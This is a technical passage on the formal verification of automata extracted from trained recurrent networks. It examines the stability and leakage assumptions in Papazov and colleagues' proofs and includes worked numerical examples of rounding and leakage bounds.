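The eight proofs are about extracted machines. To extend them to the trained networks, Papazov and colleagues need an assumption about the hidden vectors on all valid runs, including untested ones. They offer one for each extraction method and support both with experiments.

For extraction by distance, they assume that the graph is stable, meaning that adding any further valid run to the sample would change at most the names of the extracted machine's states. Adding a run therefore cannot add a new path, so the machine must already contain the path that each valid run of the network follows.

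This assumption is nearly as strong as the conclusion. The evidence for it is that the graphs stopped changing. For the universal interpreter, 77 more runs after the last change made no difference. If these were independent random draws, the zero-failure formula would still allow a 3.8% chance that the next run changes the graph. Even that figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the distance threshold using all 100 runs. The runs were also short, with five-symbol inputs for the interpreter and at most ten digits per number for addition. Chung and colleagues' result on affine networks is a reason to worry about drift on much longer runs, because these networks update the hidden vector by matrix multiplication alone.

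The second method uses the networks whose hidden vector has one coordinate per state. Each column of their matrices is a list of probabilities. Further training with a penalty pushes one entry in each column towards 1 and the rest towards 0, and the largest entry in each column then gives the machine's transition or action. Three quantities determine whether the network acts as this machine does:

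- $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the leakage $\|h_t - e_{q_t}\|_1$, the distance between the hidden vector and the exact vector for the machine's current state. It must hold for every valid input and at every step.
- $\mu$ is the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when the hidden vector is exact.
- $\rho$ is the most that rounding can change any one score.

Papazov and colleagues prove that the network and the machine act identically if

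$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho.$$

Leakage can reduce the correct action's lead by at most $\varepsilon$, because all entries in the scoring matrices lie between 0 and 1. Rounding can lower the correct action's score by $\rho$ and raise a competing score by $\rho$, which reduces the lead by another $2\rho$. If the condition holds, the correct action always keeps the highest score.

For example, suppose a parity network of this design scores "accept" 0.95 and "reject" 0.05 in Even, and the reverse in Odd, so that $\mu = 0.9$. With $\rho = 0.01$, the condition allows any leakage below 0.88. If the hidden vector is (0.9, 0.1) when the state should be Even, the leakage is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The scores are then 0.86 and 0.14, so "accept" leads by 0.72. The proof guarantees a lead of at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 before rounding, which is only 0.02 below the actual lead.

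Suppose one ten-millionth of each state's weight leaks to the other state at every step, as in the earlier example, except that weight can also return. After $t$ steps, the leakage is $1-(1-2\times10^{-7})^t$.

| Steps | Leakage | Lead before rounding | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.18 | 0.74 | yes |
| 10 million | 0.86 | 0.12 | yes |
| 15 million | 0.95 | 0.04 | no |
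| 20 million | 0.98 | 0.02 | no |

The condition fails after about 10.6 million steps. The outputs remain correct for longer, but after about 19 million steps the lead is less than 0.02 and rounding could reverse it. The same error rate would be harmless in the last-symbol machine, because the leakage there never exceeds 0.0000002. The limit $\varepsilon$ therefore also depends on whether the machine's transitions return stray weight to the correct state.

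Of the three quantities, $\mu$ is the easiest to check, because there are finitely many columns. After the extra training, the largest entry in every column was within 0.00000024 of 1, so $\mu$ was almost 1. A researcher can bound $\rho$ by analysing the computer's arithmetic. The limit $\varepsilon$ remains an assumption, which the long correct runs make plausible but do not prove.

This assumption would be unnecessary if the small probabilities were exactly zero and the arithmetic kept them at zero. Longer training reduced them to the smallest positive numbers the computer's format can represent, but not to zero. A researcher could set them to zero by hand, and the proof would then hold for the edited network.

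Any such guarantee also applies to only one way of carrying out the computation. For the distance-based extraction, Papazov and colleagues recorded hidden vectors while multiplying the matrices one step at a time, but they ran the long tests of those networks with a faster parallel method that groups the multiplications differently. The two methods can round differently, so success in the long tests is not quite evidence about the computation behind the extracted graph.

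They also trained a tanh RNN and a GRU on binary addition and on binary multiplication. Both designs reached the maximum test lengths, but they did not extract machines from these networks. The distance-based method and the stability assumption would apply unchanged, since both use only recorded vectors and actions. The leakage condition would not apply, because it requires a hidden vector with one coordinate per state.
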